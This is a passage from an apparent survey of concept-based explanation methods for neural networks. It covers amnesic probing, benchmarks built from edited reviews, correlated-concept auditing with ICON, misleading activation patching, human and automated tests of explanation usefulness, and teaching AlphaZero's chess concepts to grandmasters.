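Probes could detect where phrases start and end, yet removing this information did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the damage caused by removing a property, although six properties are too few to rule out a correlation.

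There is strong evidence that BERT uses parts of speech, but only weak evidence that it uses grammatical relations. Removing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from activations with 768 entries, which destroys nearly everything, whichever directions are chosen. When Elazar and colleagues hid the words, as in BERT's training, removing grammatical relations and removing random directions both left an accuracy of 4.7%, which by their own standard is no evidence that BERT uses grammatical relations. Removing the 12 parts of speech still lowered accuracy far more than the random control did (to 33%, against 55%).

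A model may still use a concept even if removing it doesn't hurt the model's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have finished using phrase boundaries in earlier layers. INLP also removes only the information a linear probe can read, so later layers might recover the concept in some other way.

Removing a property can also remove other information. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that the method assumes a procedure that can remove one property and nothing else. As a check, Elazar and colleagues gave BERT the correct labels back and retrained its output step. Word accuracy recovered to at least 92% for every property except grammatical relations, where it reached only 74%, so removing grammatical relations had removed other information too. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the experiments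 with INLP, found the same overall pattern, and proposed two alternatives intended to remove the property more precisely.

### Comparing explanations with edited reviews

Editing the input avoids the problem of damaged activations. If someone rewrites a restaurant review so that the food is bad and everything else stays the same, the change in the model's output is the effect of food quality. An explainer's estimate can then be compared with a measured effect. (The TAPAScore also uses edited inputs, but to test what a latent means.)

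Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built such a test from 2,299 reviews on the booking site OpenTable. Crowd workers changed what a review implied about the food, service, ambiance or noise to positive, negative or not mentioned, which expanded the collection to 15,089 texts. Five other ratings checked each edit, and for 99% of the edits the majority agreed that it had achieved its goal. For a model *f*, the effect of an edit is

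effect = *f*(edited review) − *f*(original review).

If the probability of a good rating falls from 0.9 to 0.5 when the food becomes bad, the effect is −0.4. An explainer that predicted −0.1 would be off by 0.3. The models in the main test predict a probability for each of five star ratings, so an effect is a list of five numbers. Abraham and colleagues scored each effect's direction and size separately.

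CEBaB compared TCAV's directional derivative, ConceptSHAP and INLP with three other methods. CausaLM trains a version of the model to forget a concept, S-Learner fits a regression from concept labels to the model's outputs, and CONEXP takes the difference between the model's average outputs for reviews with different labels. The baseline, which was simpler than these methods, used the model's output for a different, unedited review with the same four concept labels as the edited review.

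These are the errors for BERT, with lower numbers being better:

| Method | Error in direction | Error in size |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| S-Learner | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| INLP | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| CONEXP | 0.72 | 0.62 |
| CausaLM | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| TCAV | 1.00 | 0.78 |
| ConceptSHAP | 1.11 | 0.56 |
| Random guess | 1.00 | 0.67 |

Only INLP matched the baseline on direction, but it did no better than random guessing on GPT-2. ConceptSHAP's directions were worse than random even though the four concepts had a completeness above 0.9.

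The comparison wasn't equal, however. The baseline and S-Learner used predicted labels for all four concepts and information about what each edit was meant to achieve. TCAV and ConceptSHAP used neither, so they couldn't distinguish an edit that praised the food from one that criticised it. Their results show that sensitivity to a concept poorly predicts the effect of a particular change, though TCAV wasn't quite designed to predict that.

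Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object in *LIBERTy* that CEBaB has short texts and only four concepts, and that a person's edit only approximates the review that a different meal would have produced. In their benchmark, a language model writes CVs, descriptions of symptoms and accounts of workplace violence from an explicit causal model. To change a concept, they recalculate everything that depends on it and have the language model write the text again with the same random choices. The effects are exact for these artificial texts, which may differ from real ones.

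The most successful explainers again worked by finding comparable texts, this time using the activations of a model trained on the same data, but Toker and colleagues still found a lot of room for improvement. They also found that some commercial language models, including GPT-4o, barely responded to changes in demographic concepts such as race, possibly because their developers had trained them not to.

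### When two concepts occur together

Writing good edits takes a lot of work, and some changes, such as editing a brain scan to change the patient's income, are hard to make. Auditors therefore often score each concept from existing data, but these scores are unreliable when concepts are correlated.

Suppose an auditor has photographs of ten cars. Four of the five cars with low roofs are red, as is one of the five with high roofs. The layer being examined holds a single number, 1 for a low roof and 0 for a high one, and the model's output depends only on this number. A probe that predicts "red" whenever the number is 1 will be right for eight of the ten cars, although the layer stores nothing about colour.

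Another common score is the share of the layer's variance that a concept explains. Scored separately, "low roof" explains 100% and "red" explains 36% (the square of the 0.6 correlation between them), so both appear to matter. If the auditor enters both in one regression, starting with "low roof", the share for "red" is zero because "low roof" has already explained all the variance.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, base an auditing method on this idea:

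1. Find the weighted combination of concepts and the direction in the layer that vary together most strongly.
2. Subtract what this pair accounts for, and repeat until a new pair would add less than 1%.
3. Within each pair, enter the concepts in order of weight, largest first, and credit each one only with the variance it adds.
4. Add up each concept's credits, and report the rest of the layer's variance as unexplained.

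The list of concepts includes the outcome the model predicts, so a concept that merely accompanies the outcome gets little credit. The credit each concept gets depends on the order in the third step. If "red" came first in the example, it would get 36% and "low roof" only 64%. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that giving the shared part to the stronger concept is a convention, which they chose to reduce false alarms. If a model used both concepts, the weaker one could get too little credit.

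They first tested ICON on 90 networks trained on artificial images, for which they could calculate each concept's true importance. In the layer just before the output, ICON assigned 22% of the credit to the wrong concepts, compared with 39% for the best of seven other methods. As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the credit that linear probes gave the irrelevant concepts grew at least eightfold, while the credit ICON gave them grew by no more than a fifth. At the output, an ordinary regression did slightly better than ICON.

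In a second test, Rane and colleagues added a microscope-lens effect to photographs of skin lesions. They audited a classifier trained on photographs without the effect, using test photographs in which it was increasingly common among melanomas. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers every time, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%. When they trained classifiers on photographs with the lens, ICON's figure at the output rose to as much as 43%.

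They also audited a model that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60% accuracy. The probe pointed to sex, drinking and several health measures, while ICON pointed mainly to sex. After they retrained the model on a sample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to chance. The drop supports ICON's result, although the retrained model also had fewer scans to learn from.

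For a model that estimates age from brain scans, the probe ranked employment status and sex highest after age. ICON attributed 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to all other listed concepts combined, leaving about 22% unexplained. In a separate statistical test of eight leading concepts, the output depended on only three once age and the other concepts were known, the same three that ICON ranked highest after age.

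ICON measures what a layer encodes, which later layers don't always use. In the skin classifier trained on images that didn't show the lens, the early layers still encoded it, but later layers filtered it out. Rane and colleagues therefore recommend following a concept through several layers and confirming any suspicion with a separate test. ICON also assumes that concepts are linear, so the unexplained share could come from a missing concept or a nonlinear one.

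### Interventions that mislead

Changing a model's activations can create states that no real input would produce, although it seems like the most direct test of whether the model uses a concept. In the first example, setting "red" to 10 changed the score only because no photograph has that value.

Activation patching seems safer. It copies part of one input's activation into another's, so every value comes from a real input. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows that patching can still mislead if the copied part is a direction that mixes several entries of the activation.

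Suppose an activation has two entries. The first is 1 for red cars and −1 for blue ones, but later layers ignore it. The second would add twice its value to the score, but it is zero for every car. A researcher copies something from a red car, (1, 0), into a blue one, (−1, 0):

| Part copied | Blue car's activation afterwards | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| First entry | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Second entry | (−1, 0) | 0 |
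| Diagonal direction, (0.71, 0.71) | (0, 1) | +2 |

The red car lies further along the diagonal only because of its first entry. But moving the blue car along the diagonal changes both entries, which switches on a normally inactive pathway. The researcher may conclude that the model uses the diagonal to represent and act on "red", although colour never affects the score for a real car. A search for the direction that changes the output most would favour the diagonal. Copying several directions at once doesn't remove the risk, because a large layer probably contains many directions that hardly vary.

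In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argued that this definition of an illusion is too broad because intuitively good explanations can meet it. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how the experiments had trained and evaluated the directions. Their first point is reasonable because almost any direction can be split into a part that later layers read and a part that they don't, so the split alone doesn't indicate an error. Whether the part they read varies with the concept for real inputs is more important, and a researcher can test this by copying that part alone. In the example, copying it has no effect.

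A concept may also affect the output differently from one input to the next. Hoang and colleagues removed individual sparse autoencoder latents from Gemma 2 2B, each in many contexts, and compared how the scores for possible next words changed. They measured each change between the autoencoder's reconstructions with and without the latent, to avoid counting the autoencoder's errors. Few latents pushed the output in one consistent direction. Latents involved in recalling a city's country had more regular effects than those involved in copying a word from the prompt, as expected if the effect of copying depends on the word. An explanation therefore can't always report a single effect for a latent, even when the latent matters to the output.

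### Training the output to depend on the concepts

In *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models*, Rountree, Verma and colleagues (2026) build a causal link between concepts and output into the model instead of testing for one afterwards. Their method, CCW-Net, keeps most of a trained model unchanged but replaces its output step with two networks. The first turns the last internal activation into one vector per concept, whose length shows whether the concept is present. The second computes the output from these vectors alone.

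They borrow mediation analysis from economics and medicine, where it measures how much of a cause's effect passes through each intermediate step. Here the concepts are the steps. Besides penalising wrong outputs and wrong concepts, training encourages three properties:

- Replacing an absent concept's vector with one typical of its presence should not change the output.
- The separate contributions of the concepts that are present should add up to the correct output.
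- The contributions of all the concepts should add up to their joint effect.

The first requirement limits what users can learn from "what if" questions. Switching on an absent concept may change little, even if that concept matters a lot when it is present. An optional fourth requirement makes every present concept account for at least an equal share of the effect. This makes the explanation simpler by changing the model itself.

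Rountree and colleagues tested CCW-Net on an aircraft that follows another, using concepts such as "climb" and "dive". They compared similar situations that differed in one concept, swapped the concept vectors one at a time, and measured how much the output changed when the swapped concept had the same label in both situations. Absent concepts should contribute almost nothing to this change. With CCW-Net, 94.5% of the change came from concepts that were present, compared with 50.0% for an earlier wrapper, CW-Net, although CW-Net also predicted the concepts accurately.

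Most of the improvement came from the design of the new networks, since the figure was already 88.1% without the causal training. The improvement also depended on accurate concept labels. In a separate set of runs, corrupting 10% of the labels reduced the share from 97.3% to 71.6%, while concept accuracy hardly changed.

On bird photographs, Rountree and colleagues used the design without the causal training and set each concept to "absent" in turn. This should change nothing when the concept is already absent. Concepts that were present accounted for 91.3% of the changes, compared with 41.6% in a concept bottleneck model, so more than half of the bottleneck model's changes came from values that should already have been zero.

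All these effects occur in the wrapper, whose new output step learns from expert actions or species labels, so it may not reach an answer in the same way as the step it replaced. In a driving game, CCW-Net's error in predicting the expert's actions was 0.042, compared with 0.0015 for CW-Net, although both could complete the track. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) raises a similar question because it trains a second model on CEBaB's edited reviews to imitate how a classifier responds to each change.

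If a developer deploys the wrapper, its explanation describes the model in use. If the developer keeps using the original model, the wrapper shows that the original's activations contain the concepts and enough information to perform the task about as well as the wrapper does. The developer still has to test the original to find out whether its output step relies on those concepts.

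## Whether people can understand and learn a model's concepts

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still not help the person who reads it. Suppose a classifier recognises wolves mainly by the snow around them, and an explainer reports this accurately. Researchers could test whether readers can recognise and name the concept, whether they prefer this explanation to another, whether they can predict that the classifier will mistake a husky in snow for a wolf, or whether they make better decisions with the explanation's help. These tests can give different results. For example, someone might dislike the explanation because snow isn't part of a wolf, but still predict the classifier's mistakes well after reading it.

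The user studies of ACE, ICE and ConEx mostly tested whether people could recognize or name concepts. Fewer studies have tested whether people can use concepts to predict what a model will do.

### How many concepts people can use

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) gave 125 crowd workers explanations of a classifier that recognises scenes such as bedrooms. Each person saw ten photographs and ticked the concepts present in each. The interface added up the weights of the ticked concepts to score each of four scenes. A comparison group saw ten example pictures for each scene instead of concepts.

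| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Model's answer identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example pictures | 11.6 seconds | – | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column counts how often the model's answer had the highest score, given the concepts people had ticked. The researchers used only photographs for which ticking the correct concepts would give the model's answer the highest score, so all the errors in those groups came from misjudging which concepts were present. The concepts gave little or no advantage over examples, since the groups differed by less than five percentage points and individual scores varied widely. No group worked without explanations, so the study doesn't show how much either kind helped.

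Participants also chose between explanations with 4 to 64 concepts, after seeing what share of the model's predictions each accounted for. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend no more than 32, whereas Network Dissection draws on 1,197 concepts and Koh and colleagues' bird classifier uses 112. The limit of 32 reflects people's preferences more than their abilities, because recognition was already worse with 16 concepts than with 8. Developers looking for a fault might accept longer lists.

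Ramaswamy and colleagues also found two problems that a reader can't notice from the explanation itself. One is that the explanation depends on which labelled pictures are used to produce it. They explained the same scene classifier with two collections, ADE20k and Pascal. For ice-hockey arenas, the leading concepts were "grandstand", "goal" and "ice rink" with ADE20k but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different names to 60 of 123 units, including one that it named "pool table" with one collection and "horse" with the other. Concept activation vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity below 0.1 between the two collections, although each vector detected its concept well in its own collection.

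A concept may also be harder to learn than the class it is supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" suggests that the network detects the toilet and infers the room. On a measure of how well a classifier ranks pictures that contain something above those that don't, bathrooms scored 43%, toilets 40% and showers 19%. The median was 7.6% for concepts and 37.5% for scenes. This comparison favours the scenes, because their scores came from a network trained to recognise them, while the concept scores came from linear classifiers on another network's features. A network could also use faint evidence of a toilet without detecting toilets reliably. A concept that is hard to learn is a reason to doubt an explanation, but doesn't prove it false.

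### Predicting the model's answers

Simulatability is how well an explanation helps someone predict a model's answers. In a 2022 benchmark by Julien Colin, Thomas Fel and colleagues, participants study a model's answers together with explanations, then predict its answers for new pictures without explanations. Fel and colleagues used this benchmark to test CRAFT. CRAFT's concepts significantly improved people's predictions when the task was to spot a bias or to learn how a model identified unfamiliar leaves. They did not significantly improve predictions when the task was to understand the model's failures on ordinary photographs, which is a common reason for wanting an explanation.

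Because human studies on this scale are expensive, *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models in place of people. The language model reads a description of the task, the most important concepts for each class and, in some cases, examples of the classifier's answers. It then predicts the classifier's answers for new texts, such as which occupation the classifier will assign to a short biography. The study ran 24,560 combinations of method, dataset, classifier and prompt with GPT-4o-mini for about $7.

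Concepts from NMF helped most, followed by those from sparse autoencoders and ICA. Concepts from PCA ranked below no explanation. NMF also came first and PCA last in Zhang and colleagues' matching test with people. That similarity is encouraging, but Poché and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that people would produce the same ranking in their test.

Explanations made no detectable difference when the language model could see the class names, because it could classify a surgeon's biography without learning anything about the classifier. When the names were replaced with labels such as "Class_0", the explanations clearly helped.

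*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), a replication, found problems with both versions. It used newer language models and balanced the test so that the classifier was wrong on half of the texts. A language model that always gave the correct label would score 0.5, and one that scored 0.7 would have to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4). Yet language models scored above 0.7 on several datasets after seeing only the task and the class names. The same texts presumably misled both the language models and the classifier, so a high score is poor evidence that a language model has learned how the classifier works.

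Very different explanations could also lead to the same score. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, two methods both scored 0.712. A sparse autoencoder described a concept that supported "dentist" with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while a simpler method described a concept that counted against "dentist" with "Scholarship" and "Professor". Explanations helped more when the classes were hard to tell apart, as with anger and annoyance.

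Hiding the class names created another shortcut. Poché and colleagues added a deliberately useless explanation that links each prediction to a concept with the same name as the class. For example, "Class_0, because surgeon" reveals what Class_0 is but explains nothing about the classifier. This explanation outscored every real method. They recommend including it in future tests as a check, along with more examples of the classifier's errors. Their language models had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason step by step, so stronger ones might make better use of explanations.

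### Why preference is not understanding

Asking people which explanation they prefer is easier than testing their predictions. For *CBX-Bench*, Karadag, Oklan and colleagues (2026) collected 2,700 such judgments, mostly from students. Each participant saw a photograph, its correct class, and the predictions and top five concepts of two concept bottleneck models, then chose the more useful explanation or called the two equal. Three people judged each of 900 pairs. All three agreed on only 31% of the pairs, and 12% had no majority.

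Karadag and colleagues then asked five multimodal language models to rate each explanation from 1 to 9 and added up the ratings. The totals matched 71% of clear human preferences, compared with 50% for random rankings. With ties included, the match was 57%, compared with 35% by chance. It was 83% on photographs where people had been unanimous, but this may rest on only eight photographs with three comparisons each, which would give the percentages for the three datasets (67%, 89% and 89%).

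The ratings don't simply follow accuracy, since the most accurate of five bottleneck models received the lowest score for its explanations on one dataset. Neither the participants nor the language models could see how a bottleneck model had arrived at its concepts. Suppose two classifiers both recognise wolves by snow, but one's explanation lists "snow" and the other's lists "pointed ears" and "grey fur". Many people would prefer the second explanation because it sounds like a description of a wolf, but it would lead them to mispredict how the classifier labels a husky in snow.

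Better agreement with people wouldn't solve this problem, because an automatic judge that copied human preferences perfectly would prefer the same false explanation. The language models were told to judge faithfulness, but only by whether the weights looked plausible. Karadag and colleagues say their rankings measure relative preference and don't prove that the best-ranked explanation is sufficient or faithful.

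*Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score explanations on nine qualities, such as whether every claim is visible in the picture. Across 192 examples, the model's scores correlated above 0.60 with the average scores of three researchers on six of the nine qualities. One of the nine qualities was whether non-experts could follow the explanation, which the three researchers are poorly placed to judge.

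Some automatic scores can be checked against how people perform on tasks that have a correct answer. Dhimoila and colleagues showed people the pictures that most activated a concept in one model and asked which of two other sets of pictures came from the matching concept in another model. The odds of a correct choice were 1.5 times as high for pairs of concepts with good automatic matching scores as for pairs with poor ones. This supports using the score to compare concepts, although people can recognise a match without knowing what either model does with the concept.

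### New words for unfamiliar concepts

All these tests use concepts that people already have or can describe in a few words. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that this limits what people can learn. They assume that machines' concepts differ from people's, even where the two seem to overlap. In 2017, for example, OpenAI researchers found a unit that tracked whether a text was positive or negative and called it the "sentiment neuron". A new word for the unit would remind users that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out.

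Hewitt and colleagues argue that short words work better than long descriptions in ordinary words, because people would struggle to discuss houses if they had to describe one every time, and because short words combine into new ones such as "houseboat". They also doubt that better models will converge on human concepts, since models with superhuman abilities are likely to move further away. Whether people and models differ even on the concepts they share, as the argument assumes, is still an empirical question, and a unit called "striped" may match a person's concept closely enough for a given explanation.

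Researchers tested the idea by adding a word to the vocabulary of Gemma, a Google language model. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. The researchers used pairs of better and worse answers to train only the new word's list, so prompts without the word produced the same results as before.

One new word stood for variety. Without it, Gemma mostly chose 5 or 7 when asked repeatedly for a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target. Ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. With the new word in the prompt, Gemma's guesses became much more varied. Another word made Gemma far more likely to write answers of a requested length.

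Those two words taught human concepts to the model. To learn a concept from the model instead, the researchers trained a word on the answers that Gemma had rated highest and lowest. Asking for an "extremely good" answer with this word produced answers that Gemma rated 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 for "extremely not good". The word captured something about Gemma's ratings, but nobody tested whether people could learn to predict them.

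In a follow-up later in 2025, Hewitt and other researchers trained words for concepts such as flattery and wrong answers, then asked the model to explain what each word meant. To test an explanation, they put it in the prompt in place of the word and checked whether the model behaved the same way. Some explanations worked even though they seemed unrelated to the concept when a person read them, so an explanation can control a model without helping people understand the concept.

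### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested whether people could learn a machine's concepts without having words for them. They searched AlphaZero for concepts that strong players might not have, whereas earlier researchers had probed it for known chess concepts.

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. For a given position, the researchers compared the sequence of moves that AlphaZero preferred with weaker sequences that it had considered. They then looked for a direction *v* in the network's activations that separated the two, by solving

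minimise |*v*|₁ such that *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every step *t*.

Here *z*ₜ⁺ is the activation after *t* moves of the preferred sequence, and *z*ₜ⁻ is the activation at the same point in a weaker one. |*v*|₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries, and keeping it small favours directions with few non-zero entries. A direction of all zeros has to be ruled out because it would meet the condition trivially. Reversing the inequality finds concepts that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece. To focus on advanced ideas, they used only positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

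Researchers tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions showing the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students improved more when trained on these positions than on random ones from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

To test novelty, they collected activations from 17,184 positions in AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if combinations of directions from AlphaZero's games could rebuild it more accurately than combinations from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates. A concept can pass this test and still be familiar to a grandmaster, because the test measures how AlphaZero represents human games, not what players know.

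The participants were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each received four puzzles for each of three or four concepts and chose a move in each puzzle. They then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculations and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
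|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
| 4 | 38% | 44% |

In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the shelter of Black's king, and could retreat the bishop afterwards. The grandmaster moved the bishop directly to the retreat square, but called AlphaZero's move "clever" after seeing the calculations. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept before the lesson and two of four new ones afterwards. For another concept, which involved valuing space over material, one player found AlphaZero's move before the lesson but rejected the right move in a later puzzle because Black could try to keep a material advantage.

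The percentages are based on 12 puzzles per stage for three players and 16 for the fourth. Together they solved 13 of 52 before the lesson and 24 of 52 afterwards, with the fourth player improving by one puzzle. All four improved on new positions, which is promising because they couldn't do this just by remembering answers. But the final puzzles may have been easier, and the researchers didn't include a group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, although they had made that comparison for the artificial students. The grandmasters may have learned AlphaZero's general style, or to look for surprising moves, rather than the particular concepts.

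The study therefore provides preliminary evidence that experts can learn from examples to predict a stronger system's moves. It doesn't show that they would play better or remember the ideas later, or that ordinary players could learn them. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) searched for such concepts in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source counterpart of AlphaZero. Poupart interpreted hand-picked examples, such as a latent that seemed to respond to rook threats, but didn't try to teach them to anyone.

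### Checking a concept without a familiar name

Giving up familiar names makes some errors harder to detect. Everyone agrees on which words start with S, so Chanin and colleagues could show that a latent for those words missed "short". A new word meaning "whatever activates this latent" would have avoided a misleading label, but its meaning would have excluded "short", so the omission would not have counted as an error. Hewitt and colleagues accept that new words don't solve the problem of faithfulness, and propose judging a word by whether it communicates something useful.

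Testing whether a concept is useful isn't enough if the purpose is to catch errors, since people can steer a model well with a word they misunderstand. A stricter test would be to teach the concept to several people and have them label new cases separately. If their labels differed, they wouldn't share a concept. If they agreed with one another but not with the model, they would have learned a different concept from the model's. Agreement with the model would at least show that they could predict when the concept applies, but researchers would still have to test whether the model uses it.

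In chess, people can test a new idea by playing out the position. Someone learning an unfamiliar concept from a medical model may have no such test, and could learn the model's mistakes along with its insights. Teaching also takes time. Each grandmaster studied only three or four concepts, while a large sparse autoencoder has millions of latents. Inventing new words for a model's concepts is therefore most practical for a few important ones that people can test on new cases, and most explanations will still have to use familiar names.
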